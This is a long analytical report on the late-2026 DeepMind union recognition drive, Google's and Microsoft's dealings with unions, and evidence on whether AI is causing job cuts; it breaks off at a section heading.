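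The 98% is a share of the CWU members who voted, although several headlines said that DeepMind workers had voted to unionise, which suggests a vote of the whole staff. People who had already joined a union were likely to want recognition, and the union did not say how many of them voted. The same percentage could have come from 100 votes or 900, and only the larger number would show that most of DeepMind's London staff wanted a union. Google's spokesperson was therefore right to say that "there has been no vote to unionize", in the sense that nobody had asked the whole staff.

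The size of the proposed bargaining unit is also uncertain. Nolan puts it at around 1,000 people, and the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) puts it at over 1,000. In December, Steinhorn gave a figure of 1,200 and described this as the whole London office. But WIRED's November report refers to roughly 1,000 staff "in product-focused roles", which would leave some of DeepMind's researchers or support staff outside the unit. The difference could matter in a close contest, since half of 1,200 is 100 more people than half of 1,000.

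### What the organisers want

The most ambitious demand is that Google stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI. Google might find this hard to do for Israel even if it wanted to. According to Breese, the Nimbus contract bars Google and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular parts of the government. Google would have to renegotiate the contract, break it or wait for it to end. Another difficulty is that the union would represent about a thousand people in London, while the contracts belong to a global company run from California.

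Restoring the 2018 pledge would be simpler, since Google wrote it and followed it, at least officially, for almost seven years. But if Google only put the text back on its website, it could delete it again. For the pledge to be worth more than it was before, the organisers would need it in an agreement with the union.

They also want an independent body to oversee the ethics of Google's work. Its value would depend on its powers, and they have not made clear publicly whether it could block a contract or only comment on one. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan imagined employees taking part in reviews of ethics and product releases, or even sitting on Alphabet's board. Any of these would let employees learn about a deal earlier than they did in April 2026, when they wrote to Pichai about an agreement that was almost finished.

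A fourth demand is that each employee be free to refuse a project on moral grounds. The people Steinhorn interviewed wanted this mainly for technology that could help militaries automate killing, or help governments spy on civilians or kill them indiscriminately. This is the demand Google could most easily accept. It would spare employees from choosing between their conscience and their job, but it would not stop a project unless so many refused that Google could not staff it.

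That right would mean little unless employees also knew where their work ends up. Someone who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for every customer, including the Pentagon, and may never work on anything labelled military. The organisers therefore want more transparency about how customers use Google's AI. Classified contracts make this difficult, and employees might learn that an agreement exists without learning much about what happens under it.

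Recognition under UK law would not by itself oblige Google to bargain over any of these demands, because the statutory duty covers only pay, hours and holidays. Computer Weekly reports that DeepMind staff around the world were also considering protests and "research strikes", in which they would hold back from work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini.

### Google's refusal and the talks at Acas

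DeepMind's leadership replied to Chadfield on 19 May, near the end of the ten working days. The next day, a Google spokesperson confirmed, "We've declined the unions' request for voluntary recognition". The company favoured direct dialogue with its employees but offered to meet the unions through Acas. The CWU's press release on the reply announced that workers would "enter recognition talks" and mentioned the refusal only further down, whereas Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) put the refusal first.

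Google had not agreed to recognise a union, but its offer of talks was a normal step in the procedure and did not end the process. Muvija M (2026) explains in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* that the offer opened 20 working days of talks, which the two sides could extend by agreement. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee.

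The TUC newsletter reports that no senior managers came to the first meeting of the talks, and that the unions accused Google of not "engaging in good faith". Workers also said Google had tried to shut down discussion of the union drive. Chadfield complained in November that management had left the matter to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise".

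DeepMind's spokesperson Tom Hewett said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who didn't. The two sides' accounts conflict less than they seem to. Companies commonly send HR specialists to recognition talks, and Google may have thought this was an ordinary request about pay, hours and holidays. The organisers wanted to discuss military contracts, which nobody in HR could have decided on. The only public accounts of the meetings come from the two sides, so it is hard to tell whether Google ever seriously considered an agreement.

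### Sofia Liguori and the lifelong ban on criticism

While the talks were stalled, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who supported the campaign, resigned. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She knew nothing about Project Nimbus when she started. She learned more about it on maternity leave, while watching the war in Gaza, and came to think of her own project as "building the nice face of the devil".

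Her account of the following year illustrates the organisers' claim that internal objection fails. In August 2025 she returned to work and wrote to her team, asking how they could talk about AI for good without mentioning Nimbus. She asked to discuss the contract at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about it in internal channels. According to Liguori, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language. She also signed the April letter to Pichai, and told Bloomberg that management responded to such concerns by encouraging staff to trust the leadership.

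Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She formally resigned on 20 October. She was objecting to contracts that Google already had, whereas other AI researchers had recently quit because they feared that AI might one day turn against humanity. In her farewell letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society".

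Liguori was also defying her contract by speaking publicly, as it forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. She had been prepared for Google to fire her, but told Breese that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". She made the terms public and argued that the company had to allow criticism, because "criticism is not disparagement". She also said that in her own research she had found no other leading AI lab with such a restrictive clause.

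Other British employees then checked their contracts and found similar wording. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion and some compared the clause to Orwell's *1984*. One employee thought the clause served "to basically intimidate people" even if no court would enforce it, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026). British law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, even after they leave, but it does not cover all public criticism. It might well not protect an engineer who thinks a lawful contract is immoral.

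Google responded within weeks of the resignation. An executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees, and a spokesperson said that contracts for new recruits no longer extended the ban beyond the end of the job. The company also said that staff could raise safety concerns through internal channels. But *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees asked Google to remove the clause from existing contracts, so that they would not have to rely on an executive's assurance. By 1 December, Steinhorn reports, the company was looking at amending those contracts too.

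One engineer's departure, with the publicity that followed and pressure from colleagues, got Google to change its position on the clause without any union agreement, which complicates the claim that resignations achieve nothing. But Google gave up little by making the change, and it may even have helped the company's reputation. Google conceded nothing on the military contracts that made Liguori leave.

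### The application of 12 November and the position in December

Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), relaying an article in WIRED, reports that the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee on 12 November, asking it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The lead organisers emailed all UK staff the same day, saying they wanted collective bargaining and "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". They hope that staff at other AI companies with British offices, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, will copy their approach.

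The unions have applied to the committee, which must decide whether to accept their application before any ballot. That decision depends partly on how much support they can show. Some reports make the process sound further advanced than it is. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that DeepMind's London staff would be "voting on a union soon", but neither she nor Bot Mutiny reports that the committee has accepted the application or set a date. The CWU was already expecting a ballot "in the coming months" in May, so the organisers' timetable has slipped once.

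Staff can already join a union, and they would gain collective bargaining if the effort succeeded. Bot Mutiny puts the number affected at about 1,000, but it also writes, incorrectly, that success would make them "qualify for union membership".

There are still no public membership figures, so outsiders cannot tell how a ballot would go. The two organisers who spoke to Steinhorn hoped that more than half of the 1,200 staff would vote and that most of those would vote yes. They could reach that goal with little more than 300 yes votes, roughly the number of people reportedly seeking to join the CWU in April 2025. A majority that small might win the ballot, but Google could still say that most of its DeepMind staff had never asked for a union.

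## The case against a union: employers, unconvinced staff and divided unions

Google's response to the DeepMind organisers begins with the staff who did not ask for a union. Its spokesperson Tom Hewett said in November that the company respected "the right of employees to make an informed decision" about joining and had listened to the union's opponents as well as its supporters, according to Bot Mutiny. Google prefers to deal with employees directly rather than through union officials.

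### Dealing with staff directly

The opponents matter because a recognised union negotiates for everyone in the bargaining unit, including people who voted against it. The company and the union would settle some of the terms that an engineer was happy to discuss directly with a manager. Direct dealing can also be quicker and more flexible, since a manager can act on a complaint that week or offer one person an arrangement that nobody else needs.

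John Chadfield of the CWU replies that DeepMind's staff have already tried talking to management. "They've been ignored," he told WIRED, and they feel the company has "minimized" their problems. Sofia Liguori's year of unanswered objections to Project Nimbus is the best-documented example. Google also gives up little by respecting the choice to join, since British workers don't need its permission. Stan reported that Google let Prospect recruit in its offices only after the law on access had changed.

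Still, Google does not seem to be fighting the London campaign very hard. Steinhorn, who interviewed two of its supporters, describes DeepMind's management as "timid" and reluctant to push back too strongly. It is unclear how many employees support or oppose the union.

Direct dialogue probably serves people well when their own manager can make the decision, as with a transfer or a change of hours. It is much less useful when the decision comes from the top of the company. Meta's American staff could not get an opt-out from MCI by asking their managers, because the managers could not grant one, and they needed a petition to get even a pause button.

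### Slower decisions and out-of-date contracts

Other sceptics worry that unions slow companies down. Kyle Sobko, chief executive of the Canadian medical equipment company SonderCare, said in LeadDev's *The unions are (finally) coming for big tech* (2025) that he used to see a union as "a barrier to quick decisions". Chandrakanth Puligundla, who leads data teams at the American grocery company Albertsons, recalled that engineers, especially those in mid-career, once thought a union would get in the way of new ideas. He still thinks a union could bring needless bureaucracy to a small startup where staff can easily reach the founders and help shape the company.

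Employers can also argue that AI makes the delays caused by bargaining more harmful. Suppose a three-year contract lists a software tester's duties, and an AI agent starts doing half of them in the first year. The company may have to negotiate before it can give the tester different work, while a competitor without a union can reassign its testers right away. In a field where the tools change every few months, the company could lose business because of the delay, and its workers could eventually lose their jobs.

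But Sobko and Puligundla have both become more favourable to unions. Sobko changed his mind partly because his own staff raised burnout and unequal pay. Puligundla thinks open, collaborative startups are an exception and that the case for a union grows as a company becomes larger and more rigidly hierarchical, so his objection applies less well to Google or Meta. He also said staff at a former employer discussed forming a union after severe layoffs. They never formed one, but he said the discussion alone made the company more open about contracts, severance and working conditions. A sceptic could take this as evidence that workers can get some of the benefits without a union, though the company may have responded only because a union was a real possibility.

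A union contract can let a company change workers' duties as long as it gives them notice and retraining. Union members at Xbox, Microsoft's video game division, have asked for more movement between jobs than their employer allows. They want Microsoft to transfer people facing layoffs into open roles at its other studios, where much of the work is similar. *Xbox Unions Have Asked To Negotiate Layoff Terms For Months* (Valentine, 2026) quotes Morgan Goin, a designer at the Microsoft-owned games company ZeniMax, who suspects that managers resist because each believes their own "little fiefdom" has special requirements. Goin called this speculation, but if it is right, managers also make it harder to move staff between jobs.

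Bargaining is also meant to cause some delay. If Meta had needed to negotiate before installing MCI, the launch would have taken longer, which the petitioners would have welcomed. The delay would have hurt the business, but the data leak that followed the rushed launch did harm too.

Outright hostility to unions may now be a minority view among tech workers. LeadDev cites an August 2024 survey by Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, in which 67% of 1,900 verified tech workers said they would be likely to join a union and a third did not. The forum's users may not be typical of tech workers, and people who say they would join may not do so.

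### Nearly 700 Starbucks stores and no contract

A worker may like the idea of a union and still doubt that it would achieve anything. Employers' associations encourage this doubt by pointing to Starbucks. In October 2025 HR Policy Association's *AI, Economic Turmoil Could Pave the Way for Union Gains* noted that Starbucks Workers United had organised almost 700 coffee shops and 12,000 workers since 2021, but had no collective agreement with the company. Starbucks had also closed dozens of shops, nearly 60 of them unionised, though the union negotiated severance pay for workers at the closing shops.

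More than a year later, the union still has no contract. In mid-November 2026 its baristas were touring four cities with a protest coffee truck to promote a national boycott, according to the New York City Central Labor Council's *‘Boycott Starbucks’ Coffee Truck Tour Launches in New York City*. Starbucks Workers United still says it has won elections at nearly 700 shops, so its growth also seems to have slowed.

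The baristas blame Starbucks. They say the company briefly seemed ready to bargain after their longest strike, which began in November 2025, but then went back to stonewalling, as Jacobin's *Starbucks Workers Are Calling for a Nationwide Boycott* (2026) reports. That may be true, and it answers the charge that the union is incompetent, but an engineer deciding how to vote still needs to know whether a contract is likely. US law requires employers to bargain in good faith but not to agree to anything, so a determined company can hold out for years.

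Starbucks is also only one company. In late November 2026, a group of warehouse workers won the first collective bargaining agreement with Amazon anywhere in North America, according to Common Dreams' *'Historic Breakthrough' for Amazon Warehouse Workers Celebrated on Black Friday* (2026). Amazon had opposed unions as firmly as Starbucks. A union leader said the question was now "where they win next". That is a lot to conclude from a single agreement, but it does show that an employer so opposed to unions can eventually sign one.

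AI engineers would be harder for an employer to replace than baristas or warehouse staff, so neither group is a close match for them. Despite the Starbucks example, the HR Policy Association itself tells tech employers that the protection unions offer will become "that much more enticing" as AI threatens more jobs, and that unions will have openings at companies that have so far faced very little pressure.

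### Who decides what a company sells

Another objection to the DeepMind union would apply even if it were fast, flexible and certain to get a labour contract. Shareholders appoint the directors who decide what Google sells, and voters elect the governments that decide when to use force. If a thousand unelected AI staff in London could block a contract with the US military, they would be overruling both groups on a question of national defence.

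UK law draws roughly this line, since the statutory duty to bargain does not cover the choice of customers. Google's agreement with the Pentagon likewise leaves the limits to lawmakers. The principle also protects employees who disagree with the organisers. A union with different members might want Google to refuse work that the present organisers would be proud of, and those organisers would then be glad that staff had no veto.

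The organisers reply that they can't rely on governments to restrain themselves. One organiser who spoke to Steinhorn joined because AI can strengthen authoritarian governments, and counted the current US government among them. The democratic argument also has a gap in London, because most British employees can't vote in American or Israeli elections, so those elections give them no say over how the Pentagon or the Israeli defence ministry uses what they build.

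Many employees also want less than control over Google's sales. Joshua Carroll, the Google product manager who became active over Gaza, told KQED that he wanted to improve "how my work was being used". If employees could refuse particular projects, Google could still sign the contract. The objection is therefore strong against a union veto on military sales, which would put a few hundred voters in a London office above a government's defence policy, but it has little force against letting individuals refuse work or telling employees who the customers are.

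### Microsoft's neutrality agreement

Not every large tech company resists unions. Microsoft said it would not oppose its own workers' efforts to form them, according to Axios' *Microsoft reaches neutrality pact with labor union* (2022). Its president, Brad Smith, announced a set of principles on organised labour in June 2022. *Microsoft breaks with Amazon and Starbucks on unions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022) reported that two other big Seattle-area employers, Amazon and Starbucks, were then "fighting tooth and nail" against union drives.

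Less than two weeks later Microsoft signed a neutrality agreement with the Communications Workers of America. Under such an agreement, the employer promises not to campaign against a union while its staff decide whether they want one. In their joint announcement (Microsoft, 2022), the company and the union said that Microsoft would stay neutral when employees showed an interest in joining. Employees could discuss membership with colleagues and union representatives, provided they did not disrupt the business. They could make their choice through a streamlined process that used technology, and could keep that choice private. Any dispute over the agreement that Microsoft and the union could not settle themselves would go to fast-track arbitration.

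The agreement covered Activision Blizzard, a games company that Microsoft was trying to buy, and would take effect 60 days after the purchase. The CWA had raised concerns about the purchase but supported it once Microsoft signed the agreement. Smith told Axios that the agreement was "grounded in respect for employees". Christopher Shelton, then the union's president, said Microsoft had "pulled out a chair" for workers, who could choose whether to sit. Both men may have been sincere, but each side also had a practical reason to sign. Microsoft gained an ally while regulators examined the purchase, and the union gained a route to thousands of new members.

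Microsoft kept its word on organising. Microsoft (2023) reaffirmed the agreement when the purchase closed that October, although it no longer needed the union's support with regulators. It had already taken the same approach at ZeniMax, which the binding agreement did not cover. Fortune (2023) reported that testers there formed a union at the start of 2023 and that an arbitrator certified it without the National Labor Relations Board's slower procedure. A CWA spokesperson called Microsoft "an outlier".

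By June 2026 more than 3,500 Xbox workers had formed unions with the CWA. In a press release that otherwise criticised the company, the CWA said they had done so "without fear of retaliation or coercion". Because the CWA was in a dispute with the company at the time, its praise is fairly good evidence that neutrality worked as promised. At DeepMind, by contrast, unions have sought recognition for months without yet reaching a ballot.

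### The Xbox layoffs of 2026

By the summer of 2026, the same unions were publicly criticising Microsoft. On 29 June, amid rumours of large cuts at Xbox, members held a press conference to ask for openness and good-faith bargaining (Conditt, 2026, *Layoffs looming, Xbox union members argue for transparency and good-faith bargaining*). The headline of IBTimes UK's *'They're Just Choosing Not to Protect Us'* (2026) attributed the criticism to more than 3,500 workers, but that was the number the unions represented, and the people who spoke did so on their colleagues' behalf.

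Valentine reports that Microsoft had not officially told any of the unions about the expected cuts. Goin recalled that during the previous year's layoffs, ZeniMax's union received only about an hour's notice before the public announcement. In another case that Aftermath covered, a member of the ZeniMax testers' union said the company had already begun dismissing people in other departments when it emailed the union.

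Most of the Xbox unions also had no first contract. Testers at ZeniMax and workers at Raven Software and Blizzard Albany had agreements that regulated how Microsoft could carry out layoffs and how much severance it owed. Microsoft had to negotiate the effects of any cuts with each of the other unions. Members particularly wanted recall rights, which require a company to rehire laid-off workers if it reopens their positions within a certain period. Alison Veneto, a senior editor at Blizzard, said Microsoft had already rehired many people after earlier layoffs, and wondered what the point of those layoffs had been.

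Microsoft replied that it had a "long track record of good faith partnership" with unions, had already reached several agreements and was still negotiating across Xbox, according to GamesBeat's *CWA-represented workers at Xbox criticize Microsoft management and pending layoffs*.

On 6 July Microsoft announced 4,800 job cuts, about 2.1% of its workforce. The company said it was cutting 1,600 of those jobs from Xbox because the games business was "not healthy" and needed a reset, as Fortune's *‘Our business today is not healthy’* (2026) reports. Microsoft planned to cut 3,200 Xbox jobs in total over the following year, DeMotte (2026) reports in *Union workers rally against Xbox layoffs, fight for protections at Richardson protest*.

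Law360's *CWA Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating* reports that the CWA said the first round of layoffs included more than 400 unionised studio employees and that Microsoft had not negotiated over their jobs. Those employees are roughly a tenth of the nearly 4,000 Xbox workers the union represents. On 15 July the union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board. It argues in *Save Our Game Workers* that Microsoft had a duty to bargain over the decision to make the layoffs as well as their effects. So far these are the union's allegations, but if the board agreed, unionised studios would have much more protection than the neutrality agreement offered.

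The five provisions in the 2022 agreement made it safe and fairly easy for Xbox staff to form a union, but none mentions layoffs. They did not guarantee anyone's job, require early warning of cuts or set a deadline for a first contract. According to The Stand, the union complains that Microsoft respected the right to organise and then delayed bargaining. After an earlier round of cuts, the CWA acknowledged in a statement quoted by GamesIndustry.biz that a union "can't always protect against layoffs".

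Bargaining did produce more later. In September, nearly 2,000 workers at Blizzard won first contracts with recall rights and guaranteed severance, Jacobin's *Video Game Workers at Blizzard Won First Union Contracts* (2026) reports. Microsoft had strongly resisted recall rights in its talks with the testers' unions, so this was a real concession, but it came two months after the July announcement. The Xbox case therefore supports both the sceptics and the organisers, because a friendly employer still cut hundreds of union jobs, but a union with enough members won terms that Microsoft had previously refused.

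### Unions that back the AI industry

Tech organisers cannot count on the rest of the labour movement either. In the US, some of the strongest unions want the AI industry to grow because their members build its data centres. Excluding data centres, private construction of offices, factories and similar buildings was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*). Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in the sector.

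Data-centre work is very valuable to electricians, carpenters and plumbers, who may earn well by the hour but often have gaps between jobs. Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, which builds data centres in Northern Virginia, has gained many more working hours and taken on hundreds of apprentices. In return, construction unions have fought proposals to pause or restrict new data centres.

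Construction unions have also made agreements with AI companies. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. In April it announced a labour agreement providing union jobs on the construction of a data centre campus in Michigan for OpenAI and Oracle. That same month, Oracle's laid-off office staff, who had no union to represent them, sent their joint letter about severance.

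Some unions outside construction also support AI. The American Federation of Teachers works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train schoolteachers to use AI, and its president, Randi Weingarten, does not support a national moratorium on data centres. In August Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of the electricians' Local 26, argued in the New York Times that people who enjoy streaming films and talking to chatbots should accept the data centres that make both possible. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the Guardian that unions should oppose data centres together because of the technology those centres support. Many of Turner's members do office work, which AI threatens more directly than it does electrical work.

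Mills Rodrigo thinks this split has kept national labour leaders from campaigning against AI's expansion, even though seven in ten Americans oppose building data centres in their area. The split matters less inside a single company. An electrician in Virginia loses nothing if Google guarantees severance pay, and the Alphabet Workers Union can ask for it without settling whether the country should build more data centres. But if tech workers wanted Congress to slow AI development to save their jobs, some other union members would oppose them.

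## Are the job cuts caused by AI?

A company can connect a job cut with AI in at least four ways, though people on both sides of the argument often talk about AI layoffs as if they were all alike. The four have different consequences for workers and for a union that tries to help them.

In the simplest case, AI now does the work that the dismissed employees used to do, as when a support team shrinks because a chatbot answers most customers' questions. In other cases, a company cuts jobs in advance because managers expect that AI will soon let a smaller staff handle the work. Meta's Project OT, the internal plan to shrink many teams by 60%, rested on such an expectation.

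A company may also cut jobs to free up money for AI. KQED names Oracle, Meta, LinkedIn and Amazon among companies that have laid off thousands of people since 2022 while citing the need to spend more on things like data centres. Such cuts can happen even if AI can't do the employees' work. According to CBS News (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at a firm that tracks layoffs, said of April's job cuts that even if AI was not replacing individual jobs, it was taking "the money for those roles".

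AI may instead be an excuse for cuts the company would have made anyway, perhaps because it had hired too many people. In that case, the company mentions AI because that sounds better to investors. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* describes companies as using AI "as a pretext for layoffs to appease Wall Street". The accusation is common but hard to prove, since it concerns what executives privately thought.

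### Block's 4,000 job cuts

A single round of layoffs can fit several of these descriptions. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, is a good example because its leaders explained their reasoning at length and its later results are public. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut its staff from around 10,000 to just under 6,000. TechSpot (2026) reports that he gave AI as the main reason and stressed that Block was not in trouble. "A significantly smaller team using the tools can do more and do it better," he wrote, adding that Block was already seeing this internally.

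If that was true of the jobs Block cut, it was a case of replacement. But Dorsey's later account of how he chose the number points more to expectation. He and his colleagues asked how many people they would need if they built the company today with the latest AI tools, and settled on a cut of 40%, according to an April article in Fortune (2026). They could make that judgement about what a future company might need without listing the tasks AI had already taken over. Block kept some spare staff in case it had made mistakes, which Dorsey admitted it had.

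Block soon rehired at least four of the 4,000 workers it had laid off, according to Particle.news' *Block Rehires At Least Four Workers After 4,000 Layoffs*. One said his layoff had been a clerical error. Richard Hesse, a technical lead, said leaders agreed to rehire some of his teammates after he argued that the cuts had left critical work understaffed. In that team, at least, AI was not yet doing enough of the work to make up for the cuts. Four is a very small share of 4,000, although others may have returned without mentioning it on LinkedIn.

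Some evidence also supports the view that AI was an excuse. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, and had already cut jobs in several smaller rounds. Critics saw the February cut as an ordinary correction for overhiring. Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, answered them in a March interview with Fortune (2026) by pointing to gross profit per employee, which was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed there while Block grew from a few thousand people to around 13,000. It then rose to roughly $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block's targets implied about $2 million in 2026.

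The early figures are fair evidence against overhiring, because gross profit per employee would normally fall at a company that hired far too many people. The $2 million target is much weaker evidence, because cutting staff from 10,000 to 6,000 raises gross profit per employee by two-thirds if gross profit stays the same, even if AI contributes nothing.

Block has done well since then. In August Dorsey said that it was developing and shipping products faster, according to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026). Its adjusted operating income rose 92% to $923 million in the third quarter, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes this almost entirely to Cash App's lending business. Block could clearly manage without most of the people it dismissed, but growth in lending does not show that AI took over their work.

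Block probably did not need to cut jobs to fund data centres. It was profitable, and its known AI investment went into in-house tools such as Goose. It may still have been under some pressure to justify that investment. Ahuja said in October that tech companies were changing their structures to justify their AI spending (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*). Overall, Block's cuts fit best with expectations of what AI would be able to do, along with some real replacement of workers and probably some correction of earlier hiring.

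### The cuts that employers attribute to AI

Few companies explain their layoffs as fully as Block, so most estimates of AI layoffs rely on the reasons employers announce. The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month, it adds up the job cuts announced in the US.

Employers cited AI for 20,992 planned job cuts in November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). That was 28% of all cuts announced that month. Only market and economic conditions were cited for more cuts, at one-third of the total, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The table compares November with some earlier periods. Its May figures come from CME Group (2026), which publishes economic data for traders, and its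 June figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026).

| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June 2026 | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |

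Employers attributed more than two and a half times as many job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all cuts rose even faster, partly because the 2025 total included a surge of government job cuts that did not recur.

The monthly figures are too erratic to reflect changes in what AI can do. They were very low over the summer, then 16 times higher in November. Each month's total probably depends on when a few large employers announce cuts, so the figure for the year is a better guide than any single month.

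Most of the job cuts attributed to AI in November also came from outside the tech industry. Technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts that month, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Even if they had attributed all of them to AI, two-thirds of the AI-attributed cuts would have come from other industries. Andy Challenger said the companies now citing AI included insurers and makers of consumer products, which were tying it to long-term plans. One of those makers, Procter & Gamble, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

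The count covers cuts that companies plan to make, and a plan for 2030 may change. CME Group explains that announced cuts can include vacancies a company decides not to fill, and that some announced cuts never happen. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) also points out that the count reflects what employers say in their announcements and doesn't independently measure what caused each cut.

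The count could therefore be too high or too low. An employer that wants to impress investors may mention AI when the real problem is weak sales. Another may reorganise around AI but call it "restructuring", which Challenger lists as a separate reason. The count also combines cuts made because AI has replaced workers, cuts made because employers expect it to, and cuts made to fund data centres. It is good evidence that employers now give AI as a reason far more often than they did a year ago, but it can't show how many people AI has replaced.

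Even taken at face value, the 142,393 cuts affect only about one US employee in a thousand. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. US unemployment was 4% in November, although employers unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs that month, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

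### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

To avoid relying on employers' explanations, researchers look at who is on the payroll. The most detailed study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford University researchers use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other businesses. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million workers each month. They divide occupations into five groups by how much of the work a large language model could affect.

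There was no widespread loss of jobs in the sample. Employment rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the group of occupations most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Since 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service, and grown by about 10% in the other three groups. Their employment in the most exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed jobs. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers have had no comparable shortfall.

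Most of this gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs left or lost them less often than before. Human resources executives similarly see AI's effect mostly in combined roles and in posts that companies decide not to fill, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR, 2026). In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) likewise suggest that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment.

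The Stanford results mainly concern people whom companies never hired, and whom no union at those companies could have recruited, but Meta's and Google's organisers are responding to layoffs of existing employees, many of them experienced. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of Californian unemployment claims by Hyman and colleagues, who found tentative signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

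The researchers' best evidence that AI is responsible comes from data on how people use Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to do tasks for them, but there was no similar fall where people mostly used it to help them do their own work. Higher interest rates would affect both kinds of job, so they would not naturally produce this pattern.

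Even so, in *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap. Their lab, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), also points to studies that make AI's role less clear. Using data to 2024, Johnston and Makridis found that AI exposure was associated with higher employment across whole sectors. Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, found less hiring of young workers after ChatGPT's launch, but some of that trend may have begun earlier.

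### The wider job market

Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab track the share of American workers in each kind of job, known as the occupational mix, and compare recent changes with those of earlier periods. They explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that they would expect fewer people in the jobs most at risk if AI were automating jobs at scale.

The Yale Budget Lab has not found that AI is reducing US employment. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the lab's first analysis, in October 2025, showed the mix of jobs changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the shift had begun before AI was in wide use. An update on 14 October 2026 again found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on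 Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Yale and Stanford results are compatible. If companies employ as many developers as before but hire fewer new graduates, the occupational mix stays the same. The Yale method could detect a collapse in programming jobs, but not a change in which programmers get them.

Two studies of recent graduates are harder to reconcile. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to compare graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with previous summers. They found no spike, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. *Graduating into Disruption*, a US Census Bureau working paper published the same month as Fairlie and Wu's, found that among new graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5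 percentage points and earnings by 13%.

The findings may differ because the studies measure different things. Fairlie and Wu mainly compared recent graduates as a whole with other workers, which could hide a problem confined to certain subjects. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop also doesn't count as unemployed, and the Census Bureau paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. An earlier Brookings review, *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, judged it premature to claim that AI was harming particular groups of workers. The Stanford and Census Bureau findings have made that claim more plausible but have not settled it.

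All these studies use American data, so they cannot show what has happened to software jobs or graduate hiring in Britain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list a British study, Klein Teeselink's *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025), among many papers that reach "a range of results". The American findings still matter to British staff at Meta and Google, because executives in California make many of the decisions about their jobs.

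### Interest rates, over-hiring, tax and offshoring

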